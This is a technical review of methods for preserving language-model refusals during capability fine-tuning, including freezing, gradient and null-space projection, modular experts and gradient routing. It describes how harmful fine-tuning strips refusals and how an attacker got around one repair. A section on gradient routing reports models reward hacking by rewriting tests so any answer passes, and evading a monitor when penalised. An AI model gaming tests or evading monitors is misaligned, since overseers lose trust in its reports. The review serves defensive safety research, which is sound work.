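Emergent misalignment exposes a gap in any plan to isolate the weights behind refusals. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests, so a developer could preserve every refusal and still release a model that gives dangerous advice to people who never asked for anything harmful. Emergent misalignment does not explain why arithmetic training weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B, because insecure code is not benign data.

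## Freezing weights and projecting updates

An update cannot change a frozen weight, but it can change the inputs that weight receives. Suppose a model multiplies its input by an upstream weight of 0.8 and passes the result to a frozen detector, which triggers a refusal when the result exceeds 0.5. A harmful request has the input 1, so the detector receives 0.8 and the model refuses. If a capability update lowers the upstream weight to 0.4, the detector receives 0.4 for the same request and the model complies, even though the detector has not changed.

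The altered two-bit machine had the same fault: Alice could not write to b, but she could change a value that Bob's command read. To rule this out, the developer has to protect everything that the safety output depends on. Let z(x; θ) be the list of values that the frozen part receives from the rest of the model on prompt x. If the frozen part alone produces the safety output, that output stays the same provided that

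z(x; θ′) = z(x; θ) for every prompt x in the safety domain S

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the update had lowered the upstream weight only to 0.6, the detector would still have triggered. A developer who only needs to preserve the refusal can therefore allow changes within a margin, as methods that certify whole regions of weights do.

Similar shifts occur in real models. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones from a chat model's activations. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples and applied the unchanged classifier again. Across six models, a random harmful prompt still scored higher than a random harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time. But the scores had moved relative to the classifier's old threshold, and its accuracy was 60% or less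 in 49 of 72 measurements.

### Why a transformer leaves paths open

*What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) states the condition in terms of connections. Training cannot disturb a frozen group of units if no path leads to it from a trainable weight. Aguilar tested this on a small image network that could recognise everyday objects, training it to read digits. In one version, Aguilar froze 70% of the units and cut every connection from a trainable unit to a frozen one. This version kept 57.3% accuracy on the objects and read about 81% of the digits correctly. Gently fine-tuning the whole network left object accuracy at 32.6%. With only 40% of the units frozen, however, the isolated version's object accuracy was 18.5%, lower than with gentle fine-tuning.

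Isolating the frozen units mattered more than choosing which units to freeze. When Aguilar left the connections in place and froze the 70% of units that contributed most, the network forgot more than when the frozen units were chosen at random.

A developer cannot easily cut the paths from trainable weights to frozen units in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, because every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. Layer 20, for example, receives the sum of everything earlier layers have added. Attention also carries information between tokens, so a change in how the model processes one token can alter the input to a frozen unit at another. Cutting every such path would deprive the frozen units of most of the information the model has computed about the request.

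Freezing every layer up to a certain depth preserves those layers' values exactly on any prompt. But the later layers still add to the residual stream, and the model chooses its next token from the total. Suppose the frozen layers contribute 1.0 towards refusing, the later ones contribute 0.2, and the model refuses when the total is positive. If an update changes the later contribution to −1.3, the total becomes −0.3 and the model complies. The whole model meets the condition only if every trainable layer adds exactly what it added before on every prompt in S.

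Partial freezing can still reduce forgetting. Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 generated facts and tested it on three general multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 0.25. The model's lowest score on the three tests fell from 0.577 to 0.263 after full fine-tuning, but only to 0.356 with the attention weights frozen, and to 0.426 with a random 35% of the feed-forward weights frozen too. All versions learned about 99% of the facts.

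The best results came from choosing those feed-forward weights by how much a change in them would disturb the model. In a layer y = Wx, changing the weight wᵢⱼ by δ changes the output yᵢ by δxⱼ. Aguilar therefore scored each weight by

rᵢ² × average of xⱼ²

where r measures how strongly later computation amplifies the change. Freezing the 35% with the highest scores kept the model at 0.502, roughly as good as choosing by a standard method that needs gradients. These tests measured general ability, not refusals, and even the best version lost some of it.

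### Freezing the layers that restore refusals

Lee and colleagues chose which layers to freeze by experimenting on models that had already lost their refusals. They ran the damaged model and the intact one on the same text, and replaced the damaged model's residual stream at one layer with the intact model's. Replacing it at early layers had little effect, but replacing it from a certain depth onwards restored the refusals. A developer might reasonably conclude that the layers up to that depth are the ones to protect.

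In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this meant freezing the first 18 of 32 layers. Lee and colleagues then trained only the remaining layers on 100 harmful examples. The refusal rate fell from 92–96% to at most 1%, no better than without freezing. The other five models also stopped refusing almost entirely. When they repeated the replacement experiment on the Llama model, the depth at which refusals returned had moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28, above the frozen layers.

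Freezing made the responses somewhat less harmful, an effect that counting only refusals would have missed. Llama Guard labelled 23% to 63% of OLMo-2-13B's responses unsafe with freezing, compared with 89% to 95% without it. Across the six models, the share of responses that were neither refusals nor unsafe rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these responses contained a legal or ethical warning.

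Freezing also protected the model less as the amount of harmful data grew. With ten harmful examples, the partly frozen Llama model still refused almost as often as before, but with 25 its refusal rate fell sharply. When trained on a mixed set of 100 examples, 5% of them harmful, it learned its task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing may therefore help a company whose data accidentally include a few harmful examples, but it offers little protection against someone who chooses the data.

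Studies disagree about whether freezing weights preserves refusals when a model is trained on harmless data. Wei and colleagues froze the weights that scored highest for safety, but training on 100 Alpaca examples still removed most refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues cite another team that also found freezing insufficient. But in 2025 Shen Li and colleagues proposed freezing a band of consecutive middle layers, and this largely preserved refusals during training on ordinary instructions. One possible reason for the difference is that they froze whole layers instead of scattered weights. When Lee and colleagues froze the published bands and trained on harmful examples, four models refused at most 19% of harmful requests, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well.

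### Preserving old tasks exactly

Two older designs do meet the sufficient condition. In 2016, Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced progressive networks, which add a new column of layers for every new task and freeze the old columns. The new column can read the old one, but no connection runs back. With two columns, layer k computes

old column: aₖ = f(Wₖ aₖ₋₁)
new column: bₖ = f(Vₖ bₖ₋₁ + Uₖ aₖ₋₁)

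Here f is a fixed function applied to each unit. Training changes only V and U, and neither appears in the first equation. The old column therefore gives the same output as before for every input, whatever the new training data contain. This is the identical-behaviour version of noninterference, and it holds without any testing. However, the network grows with every task.

PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik introduced in 2017, keeps the network the same size. After training on the first task, it sets the least important weights to zero, briefly retrains the others to recover lost accuracy, and freezes them. It then trains the zeroed weights on the second task, which can also use the frozen ones. Suppose a network has 100 weights, of which the first task keeps 40 and the second adds 30. To run the first task, the system switches off all but the original 40, so it computes exactly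 what it did before the second task began. The first task can still lose some accuracy when weights are set to zero.

Both guarantees apply only if the system correctly identifies the task. This is easy when a user picks "birds" or "cars" before submitting a photograph, but a chat model gets no such label with a question about mixing chemicals. If the system sends a dangerous question to the new chemistry column, the old column can still refuse such questions, but it isn't used. Noninterference for the whole system therefore depends on the component that chooses the column.

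### Projecting an update

Instead of freezing particular weights, a developer can let all of them move but restrict the direction of the update. The method uses the same split that Ponkshe and colleagues applied to finished updates, with the columns of U spanning a safety subspace. It applies the split to g, the gradient of the capability loss, at each step and keeps only the orthogonal part:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

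For example, if the safety subspace is the direction (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), the projected gradient g̃ is (0, 0.8). If the subspace contains the gradient of a safety loss, a small step along g̃ leaves that loss unchanged to first order. The remaining change is proportional to the square of the step size, so it is tiny for one step but can build up over many.

Another kind of projection can be exact for steps of any size. In a layer y = Wx, an update ΔW affects a prompt only through ΔWx. Let the columns of X be the inputs that the layer receives on a collection of harmful prompts. The developer computes the matrix XXᵀ, finds its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, and makes them the columns of Q. These directions are perpendicular to every column of X, so the projector P = QQᵀ satisfies PX = 0. Replacing ΔW with ΔWP then gives

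(W + ΔWP)X = WX + ΔW(PX) = WX

A null-space projection restricts a weight update ΔW so that the layer's output on a chosen collection of prompts stays the same, however large ΔW becomes. Suppose a harmful prompt in the collection produces the layer input (1, 0) and an arithmetic problem outside it produces (1, 1). The projector sets the first entry of any update to zero, so an update of (−0.4, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.6). The output then changes by 0 on the harmful prompt and by 0.6 on the arithmetic problem. But on a harmful prompt outside the collection, with the input (0.9, 0.3), the output changes by 0.18.

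Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, use this projection in their GuardSpace method. They prove the equation above for single layers, and the result extends to a whole model if every trainable matrix has its own projector. The first layer's outputs on the collected prompts are then unchanged, so the second layer receives the same inputs and its outputs are unchanged too, and the same holds for each later layer. Null-space projection can therefore satisfy the sufficient condition without freezing every weight that safety behaviour uses.

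However, the guarantee fixes the probabilities only for the first token of the response, because X contains inputs from the prompts and not those for later tokens. There may also be no exact null space. A layer in Llama-2-7B takes inputs with 4,096 entries, and 520 prompts of a dozen tokens each supply 6,240 columns. If 4,096 of those columns are linearly independent, no eigenvalue is zero. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a similar projector from directions with small eigenvalues, so an update may still have a small effect on how the model processes harmful prompts.

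### How well projection works

Early methods for protecting refusals projected updates after training. Safe LoRA, which Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, projects each LoRA update onto a subspace derived from the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the same difference during training, but as a penalty. If C projects onto the alignment direction and I is the identity matrix, they minimise

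task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

Yang and colleagues' penalty discourages movement outside the alignment direction, whereas methods of this kind usually discourage movement inside a safety subspace. They justify it by showing that updates from harmful data are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. But in a space with so many dimensions, nearly every update is almost perpendicular to any one direction, so the penalty may work partly by keeping the whole update small.

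Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harm is the share of responses to harmful requests that a classifier flagged as unsafe. The first two results columns show averages over four tasks whose training data were 10% harmful, and the last two show results after training on clean school arithmetic.

| Method | Harm, mixed data (%) | Task score, mixed data | Harm, clean arithmetic (%) | Accuracy, clean arithmetic (%) |
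|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.4 | 34.6 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| LoRA | 43.1 | 62.7 | 8.8 | 24.6 |
| Safe LoRA | 17.8 | 60.4 | 8.8 | 24.6 |
| AsFT | 8.1 | 62.8 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| GuardSpace | 2.7 | 64.4 | 2.8 | 26.0 |

GuardSpace kept harm below the original model's level and had the best task scores. The clean data did little damage even with plain LoRA, so the comparison mostly shows how well the methods limit damage from harmful examples. In arithmetic training with 10% harmful data, removing the projector raised GuardSpace's harm from 3.6% to 52.0%. Removing its other component, which chooses the adapters' starting weights, raised harm only to 5.2%, so the projector provides most of the protection.

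The method also worked on harmful prompts outside its collection. Zhang and colleagues built one projector from toxic prompts about gender, race and religion, then tested the model on prompts about disability. The harm score was 0.59%, the same as the original model's, compared with 34.4% for LoRA. After arithmetic training, harm was 24.8% with 120 prompts in the collection, but between 3.6% and 5.2% with 220 or more.

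Behaviour still changed with GuardSpace. On two other sets of harmful requests, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 3.3% on one and from 8.0% to 12.9% on the other. Zhang and colleagues also compared internal representations on 180 harmful prompts before and after training. The average distance was 1.74 for GuardSpace and 9.71 for LoRA. Exact preservation would give zero.

Repairs made after training are harder to rely on. After short harmful fine-tunes of the attention weights had destroyed refusals in four models, Lee and colleagues restored the refusals by removing the two largest singular directions from the updates. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, ordinary changes to the training settings weakened the repair, and an attacker who knew about it defeated it by spreading the update over more directions. A guarantee that holds for every dataset has to cover that attacker.

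### The theory of alignment collapse

Springer and colleagues argue that keeping an update away from the safety subspace at the start is not enough, because the curvature of the capability loss can bend training back into it. Their theory uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's responses are to small changes in its weights. For a response y to a prompt x, let v be the gradient of log p(y | x; θ). The Fisher matrix F is the average of vvᵀ over safety prompts and the model's own responses to them. If an update changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the loss of safety is approximately

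½ ΔᵀFΔ

Suppose F has the value 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Moving 0.1 in the first direction incurs a penalty of 0.5, while moving as far in the second incurs 0.00005. The safety subspace consists of the few directions with the largest values of F.

At first sight, an unrelated update should almost never hit such a subspace. In a model with a billion weights, a random update has on average only one ten-millionth of its squared length in a given set of 100 directions. But training updates aren't random. Springer and colleagues describe when one can cause damage in their Alignment Instability Condition. Let P project onto the safety subspace, g be the initial gradient of the capability loss, and H be its Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The condition has three parts:

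- Low-rank sensitivity: F is at least λ in each of d directions, and its remaining eigenvalues add up to at most ε.
- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first step almost entirely avoids the safety subspace.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, so the gradient turns towards the safety subspace as training proceeds.

After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³

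The first term has almost no component in the safety subspace, but the second does, so drift into the subspace, weighted by its sensitivity, grows as (γ/2)t², apart from smaller terms. The loss of safety depends on the square of this drift, so it grows as (γ²/8)t⁴.

A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let u be the capability weight and s the safety weight, both starting at 0. The capability loss is −u + us and the safety loss is ½s². The initial gradient of the capability loss is (−1, 0), so training at first raises u and leaves s alone, and a developer who checked only this gradient would find no conflict. Once u is positive, the gradient has a component u in the direction of s, and training pushes s below zero. After a small training time t, s is about −t²/2 and the safety loss is about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time makes the drift in s four times as large and the safety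 loss 16 times as large.

The general proof has a gap because its lower bound on the loss of safety includes an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The bound therefore does not guarantee any loss of safety early in training unless that error is smaller than the proof allows. The two-weight model avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic.

### Tests of the theory

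Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated it, as the first part of their condition requires. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their baseline model before its safety alignment, where the largest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

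Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
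| School arithmetic, 100 examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen to damage safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The overlap score used to predict the damage was essentially ΔᵀFΔ for the finished update, with both Δ and F compressed by a random projection. Under full fine-tuning, bad advice and openly harmful data had high scores, while the harmless datasets had much lower ones. The Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety were an exception, because they did serious damage despite their low overlap. Arithmetic data also fits the theory poorly, since it had low overlap but made Qwen almost as harmful as bad medical advice did.

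Under LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harm in either model. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes the old Fisher matrix a poor guide. They also suggest that predicting damage from LoRA may require measuring curvature. In any case, the score can only be computed from the finished weight changes, so it could flag a bad update before safety testing but not before training.

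None of these experiments tests the t⁴ law. A test would require measuring safety loss at many points early in training and computing the coupling γ, which Springer and colleagues say takes too much compute. The theory also assumes infinitely small training steps and a smooth loss. Its simplest form assumes that the old model already gives ideal responses to every safety prompt, so any change counts as a loss, even one that makes the model refuse more firmly. An appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker one. The damage that the paper calls inevitable follows only when all three parts of the condition hold. In the table, two of the Llama models trained with LoRA on harmless data were no more harmful than the original.

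### Recomputing the projection

The theorem describes ordinary gradient descent, which does not project its updates. In the two-weight model, removing the s component from every gradient would keep s at 0. Springer and colleagues argue that fixed projections still fail because the safety subspace turns as the weights change. They show that the t⁴ growth in ordinary training can persist when the subspace turns, but they don't prove that training with a fixed projection must fail.

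A small change to the example shows how a fixed projection could fail. Suppose the model becomes unsafe when s + u² exceeds 0.5. At the start, this sum is sensitive only to s, so the fixed projection holds s at 0 and lets u grow. When u reaches 0.8, the sum is 0.64 and the model is unsafe. At any u, the sensitive direction in (u, s) coordinates is (2u, 1). A projection recomputed before each move lets u rise by δ only if s falls by 2uδ, so the move adds only δ² to the sum.

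| When the developer recomputes the projection | s + u² when u reaches 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.64 |
| Once, when u is 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Before every rise of 0.1 in u | 0.08 |
| Before every rise of 0.01 in u | 0.008 |

Recomputing the projection can therefore keep the damage small, though not at exactly zero.

There is some evidence that safety geometry moves in real models. Guo and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix in each layer before and after training on 100 harmless examples. It rose by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for science questions, and fell in the middle layers. The eigenvalue measures how sensitive the model is, so these changes don't show whether the sensitive directions moved. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the internal representations behind refusals also drift and become distorted during fine-tuning.

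The best available comparison of fixed and recomputed projections comes from safety training, where projection was used to protect general abilities rather than safety behaviour. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the protected subspace every few steps from gradients on a small set of general examples. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short factual questions, broad knowledge and instruction following.

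| Projection | Short facts | Broad knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before safety training | 3.33 | 73.50 | 64.33 |
| None | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.22 |
| Fixed | 1.50 | 74.93 | 60.81 |
| Recomputed every 10 steps | 2.91 | 72.93 | 61.92 |
| Recomputed every 5 steps | 3.35 | 72.79 | 63.40 |
| Recomputed every 2 steps | 3.49 | 72.36 | 59.89 |

On short facts, the fixed projection was no better than no projection, while frequent recomputation prevented the loss entirely. But the fixed projection was best on broad knowledge, and the most frequent recomputation was worst on instructions. These results support recomputing the subspace for some abilities, but they do not show that doing so would protect refusals during capability training. Recomputing also takes time. In another experiment, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without it.

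GuardSpace is evidence against the strongest form of the argument by Springer and colleagues, who cite it as a defence that works only at the start. Its projector is fixed, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the attack success rate stayed close to its minimum through ten passes over the training data. Without the projector, the rate rose above 20% after about seven passes. One reason, which follows from the algebra, is that the layer inputs that define the projector stay the same on the collected prompts throughout training, so the projector does not go out of date. The inputs could still drift on other prompts, and ten passes over 1,000 examples is a short test.

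*SafeAnchor* (2026) tests a longer sequence of updates, adapting Llama-2-7B-Chat to three domains in turn. With plain LoRA, the safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6. SafeGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with safety, slowed the decline, but the score still fell to 67.4. With SafeAnchor's own method, which also protects a safety subspace, the score fell by 6.2 points to 85.2, and task performance stayed within 1.3 points of plain LoRA.

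## Modular architectures and expert routing

Freezing and projection are meant to protect safety behaviour in models that were not designed to keep it separate. A developer could instead build a model from modules, dedicate one to safety, and add or replace the others later. The mixture of experts is a natural starting point because its layers already contain parallel subnetworks.

### How a router mixes experts

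As well as attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. An MoE replaces this network with several experts and a router. For a token with input x, the router gives each expert i a score rᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

The layer multiplies what each expert computes by its weight and adds up the results:

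output = Σᵢ wᵢ Eᵢ(x)

In most MoE models, this sum includes only the k experts with the largest weights. Every token passes through the same embeddings, attention steps and final output layer, whichever experts it uses.

Suppose a layer has a safety expert and a general expert, and a harmful request gives them scores of 2 and 1, so their weights are 73% and 27%. The developer adds a chemistry expert and changes nothing else, and the same request gives the new expert a score of 3. The safety expert's weight falls to 24% and the general expert's to 9%, while the chemistry expert gets 67%.

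This can reverse the model's decision. Suppose the safety expert adds 1 towards refusing, the general expert subtracts 1, the rest of the model subtracts 0.3, and the model refuses when the total is positive. Before the update, the total is 0.73 − 0.27 − 0.3 = 0.16. Afterwards, even if the chemistry expert contributes nothing, the total is 0.24 − 0.09 − 0.3 = −0.15, and the model complies. If the layer used only one expert per token, the chemistry expert would displace the safety expert completely.

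Nobody changed the safety expert in this example, so freezing it would not have helped. A frozen expert's effect on the response depends on its share of the routing weight and the input it receives.

### Experts trained separately

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tested a modular design on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), adds experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a model that has already finished its chat training.

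For each new domain, the team builds a model with two experts. The anchor expert is a frozen copy of the chat model's feed-forward networks. The domain expert starts from the pretrained version of those networks, before any chat training, and learns the new skill. The maths and code experts get continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the tool-use and safety experts get only fine-tuning. The safety expert learns from examples to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The team mixes general instruction data into every expert's fine-tuning.

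The shared layers stay frozen during continued pretraining. Fine-tuning also trains the embeddings and the output layer, and reinforcement learning trains all the shared layers. This leaves the four domain models with different shared layers, which the team averages. It then puts the anchor and the four domain experts into one model and trains only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data. In the main version, all five experts process every token.

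The safety score is an average over five tests. Four mainly measure how the model handles harmful requests, and the fifth, from WildJailbreak, measures whether it still answers harmless ones. The safety expert scored 94.6 in its own two-expert model and 94.0 in the combined model, so adding the other experts lowered the average by only 0.6 points. An ordinary model retrained on all the domains' fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data scored 92.8. BAR's small advantage over the retrained model came from handling harmful requests better, since the retrained model scored much higher on the harmless ones (98.8 against 88.0).

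According to the paper's abstract, the method causes "no degradation to existing domains", and the average results mostly support this. The table shows the safety test results as the team added experts one at a time.

| Experts added so far | HarmBench | TrustLLM | WildGuard | DAN | WildJailbreak (harmless) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.8 | 21.8 | 68.4 | 13.3 | 100.0 | 51.3 |
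| Maths | 62.5 | 50.8 | 77.2 | 58.3 | 98.8 | 69.5 |
| Maths, code | 59.4 | 60.2 | 78.1 | 65.7 | 98.8 | 72.4 |
| Maths, code, tool use | 62.8 | 63.3 | 77.6 | 72.0 | 98.8 | 74.9 |
| All four | 90.0 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |

Adding only the maths expert raised the safety average from 51.3 to 69.5, even though the anchor expert kept the starting model's feed-forward weights. If noninterference requires identical behaviour, this improvement violates it just as an equally large fall would. Adding the code expert next lowered the HarmBench score by 3.1 points, even though the safety average rose.

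The rise probably came from the general instruction data. When Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned a maths expert on maths data alone, the safety average fell from 51.3 to 43.2 and the HarmBench score from 52.8 to 32.2. With general data in the mixture, the safety average rose to 72.7 after the same stage of training. The anchor expert stayed frozen in both cases, so the data used to train a supposedly separate maths expert determined whether the whole model became safer or less safe.

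Since the team added the safety expert last, the table cannot show how adding a new skill affects a well-trained safety expert. The upgrade experiment comes closer to testing this. The team replaced a code expert trained on older data with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, and kept the other experts fixed. The code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and the safety average fell from 94.3 to 94.0. HarmBench fell by 1.8 points and DAN by 1.0, while the score for harmless requests rose by 0.8. Changes this small may be noise, because the paper reports HarmBench scores of both 90.0 and 89.1 for what appears to be the same combined model. A similar upgrade to the maths expert raised the safety average from 92.9 to 94.0.

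This is encouraging for a developer who wants good average safety after an upgrade. But replacing the code expert changes the average of the shared layers, which changes the input that the safety expert receives. The team also retrains the router after every upgrade on examples from all domains, including safety. Each upgrade therefore includes a little new safety training, which may repair some of the damage the new expert would otherwise cause.

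### Freezing the shared layers

An earlier design, *FlexOlmo* (2025), avoids the averaging. Each organisation that owns data starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights, and continues training on 50 billion tokens of its own. According to Morrison and colleagues, the shared layers stay frozen during this step and only the new expert's feed-forward weights change. Every expert therefore learns to work with the same attention layers, and adding another expert leaves those layers unchanged.

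The largest version of *FlexOlmo* has eight experts and 37 billion parameters. It uses four experts and 20 billion parameters for each token, so a new expert can still replace an old one among the selected four. Training the router after combining the experts is optional. Skipping that step avoids one source of change but doesn't prevent a new expert from reducing the routing weight of the others.

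Freezing the shared layers worked for continued pretraining, but Morrison and colleagues found that it failed for later training. Their tool-use expert had to learn special tokens that mark a call to an outside program. It scored 46.4 on tool use when the embeddings and output layer were unfrozen, but only 20.3 when they were frozen, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no such training. In reinforcement learning on maths, the reward stayed flat when the shared layers were frozen, so the model learned almost nothing.

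The team's explanation is that continued pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feed-forward networks can store, while chat training and reinforcement learning also change how a model attends to its input. If so, how much of an update's benefit is lost to freezing depends on what the update adds. A developer may lose little when adding medical facts, but could lose nearly all the benefit when adding tool use or longer reasoning.

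### Choosing where gradients go

Gradient routing instead creates separation by controlling which weights each training example may change. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) applies it during pretraining with a method called GRAM. Each layer has a large core network and several small modules, one for each specialised subject. Text the developer has labelled as virology always updates the virology module, but updates the core only with a probability the developer chooses. Whoever deploys the model, rather than a learned router, switches each module on or off, and each layer adds the outputs of its active modules to the core's output.

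The purpose is access control, which corresponds to the secrecy reading of noninterference. A user without clearance for virology gets the model with the virology module turned off, and that model should contain no more knowledge of virology than one trained without the virology data.

Roland and colleagues measure separation as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a given kind of text as well as the model being tested, so a ratio of 0.77 means 77% of the training. They first trained a model with 26 million weights on synthetic children's stories, with four of the 48 topics assigned to modules. The table compares this model with separate models trained on filtered data, a method that keeps a subject out exactly but takes a lot of compute.

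| | Ordinary stories | Topic with its module on | Topic with its module off | Removed topic after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

For the filtered models, "on" means that the training data included the topic and "off" means that it did not. The ratio for a missing topic is as high as 0.77 because the models learn most of the language needed to predict it from other stories. GRAM came close to matching filtering with one training run, whereas filtering needed five. The two methods also gave similar results on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models with up to 5 billion weights.

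The match is close but not exact, because the core learned from 30% of the specialised batches in the story experiment. Roland and colleagues also varied that percentage. At 0%, the ratio was 0.90 for ordinary stories and 0.88 for topics with their module on. At 100%, these ratios rose to 0.97 and 1.04, but the ratio for supposedly removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. Better separation therefore came with somewhat lower performance on everything the model was meant to keep.

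Even the strictest of these settings let the specialised data influence the core indirectly. In half of the batches of ordinary stories, training also switched on a randomly chosen module. What that module had learned from specialised text affected the model's errors, which determined how the core's weights changed. To make the core fully independent of the specialised data, a developer would also have to set the probability of switching on a module in these batches to zero, and neither of the paper's sweeps tests both probabilities at zero.

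Switching modules on during ordinary training reduces how much they disrupt the core's predictions on ordinary text. Without this step, the ratio for ordinary stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on, because the module had never been trained on ordinary text. At intermediate settings, both ratios were about 0.93.

This matters more for capability updates than for access control, because the user has to turn on a new skill's module to use it. Even if the core is fully independent of the capability data, that does not guarantee the same refusals once another module adds to the core's output. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and leave open how later chat training, including refusal training, would affect the separation.

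In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use gradient routing during reinforcement learning to stop a model from learning bad behaviour along with a skill. They target reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended, for example by rewriting a test so that any answer passes. They attach two adapters, called "retain" and "forget", to a frozen base model. A monitor checks each attempt for hacks. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, and all others update both. After training, the developer removes the forget adapter.

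In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by editing code, and the monitor could recognise only one form of hacking. With both adapters in place, the model used that form in up to 38% of attempts. After the team removed the forget adapter, hacks of all forms together made up 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for the base model. On a version of the task that left no room for hacking, the model's solve rate was still roughly 16 percentage points above the base model's. When the team removed the same adapter from a model trained without routing, about 22% of attempts were hacks, so removing the adapter does not by itself explain the result. When the team instead penalised flagged attempts, a more common remedy, about 26% of attempts used a hack that the monitor could not recognise.

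The separation also held in a larger fine-tuning experiment, a single training run with Qwen3-32B. Although the monitor had labelled only a fifth of the hacking examples in the training data, the finished model never hacked on 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to. The untrained model hacked on roughly 30% of them.

The procedure does not guarantee such a clean split. Undetected hacks update the retain adapter too, and Ward and colleagues report that removing the forget adapter fails if what it learns from detected hacks does not carry over to undetected ones. Useful learning can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. In four altered versions of the coding tests, removing the adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The only exact property is that removing both adapters restores the old model, without the new skill, because the base is frozen.

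### Whether ordinary models have safety experts

All these designs assign a role to each part in advance. In an ordinary MoE, training determines what each expert does. Several research teams have reported experts that the router selects much more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. If a few such experts produced the refusals, a developer could freeze them and train the rest.

The number of experts that stand out depends on how routing is measured. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared routing on harmful and harmless prompts. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a few experts stood out when they counted only the top-ranked expert for each token. But the model uses four of 32 experts per token and weights them almost equally. When they counted all four, the apparent concentration largely disappeared, and routing entropy,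 which measures how evenly routing spreads across experts, rose by 38%.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that particular experts can matter. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, they trained models to refuse disguised harmful requests, such as those placed in a fictional story. Their method, RASA, finds the experts that become more active when a disguise succeeds, trains only those to refuse, and then trains the router to treat disguised requests like plain ones. In OLMoE, a small open MoE, this raised the share of harmless responses to one type of disguise from 10% to 100%. The share fell to 31% when they restored the old weights of the selected experts (10% to 15% of each layer), but only to 92% when they restored the same number of random experts.

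That contrast is not very surprising, because RASA had trained only the router and the experts it selected, and undoing changes where training made them should undo most of the effect. A more informative result came from copying only the retrained experts into the original model, which raised its share of harmless responses from 10% to 74%. The experts accounted for most of the improvement, and the rest evidently depended on the retrained router.

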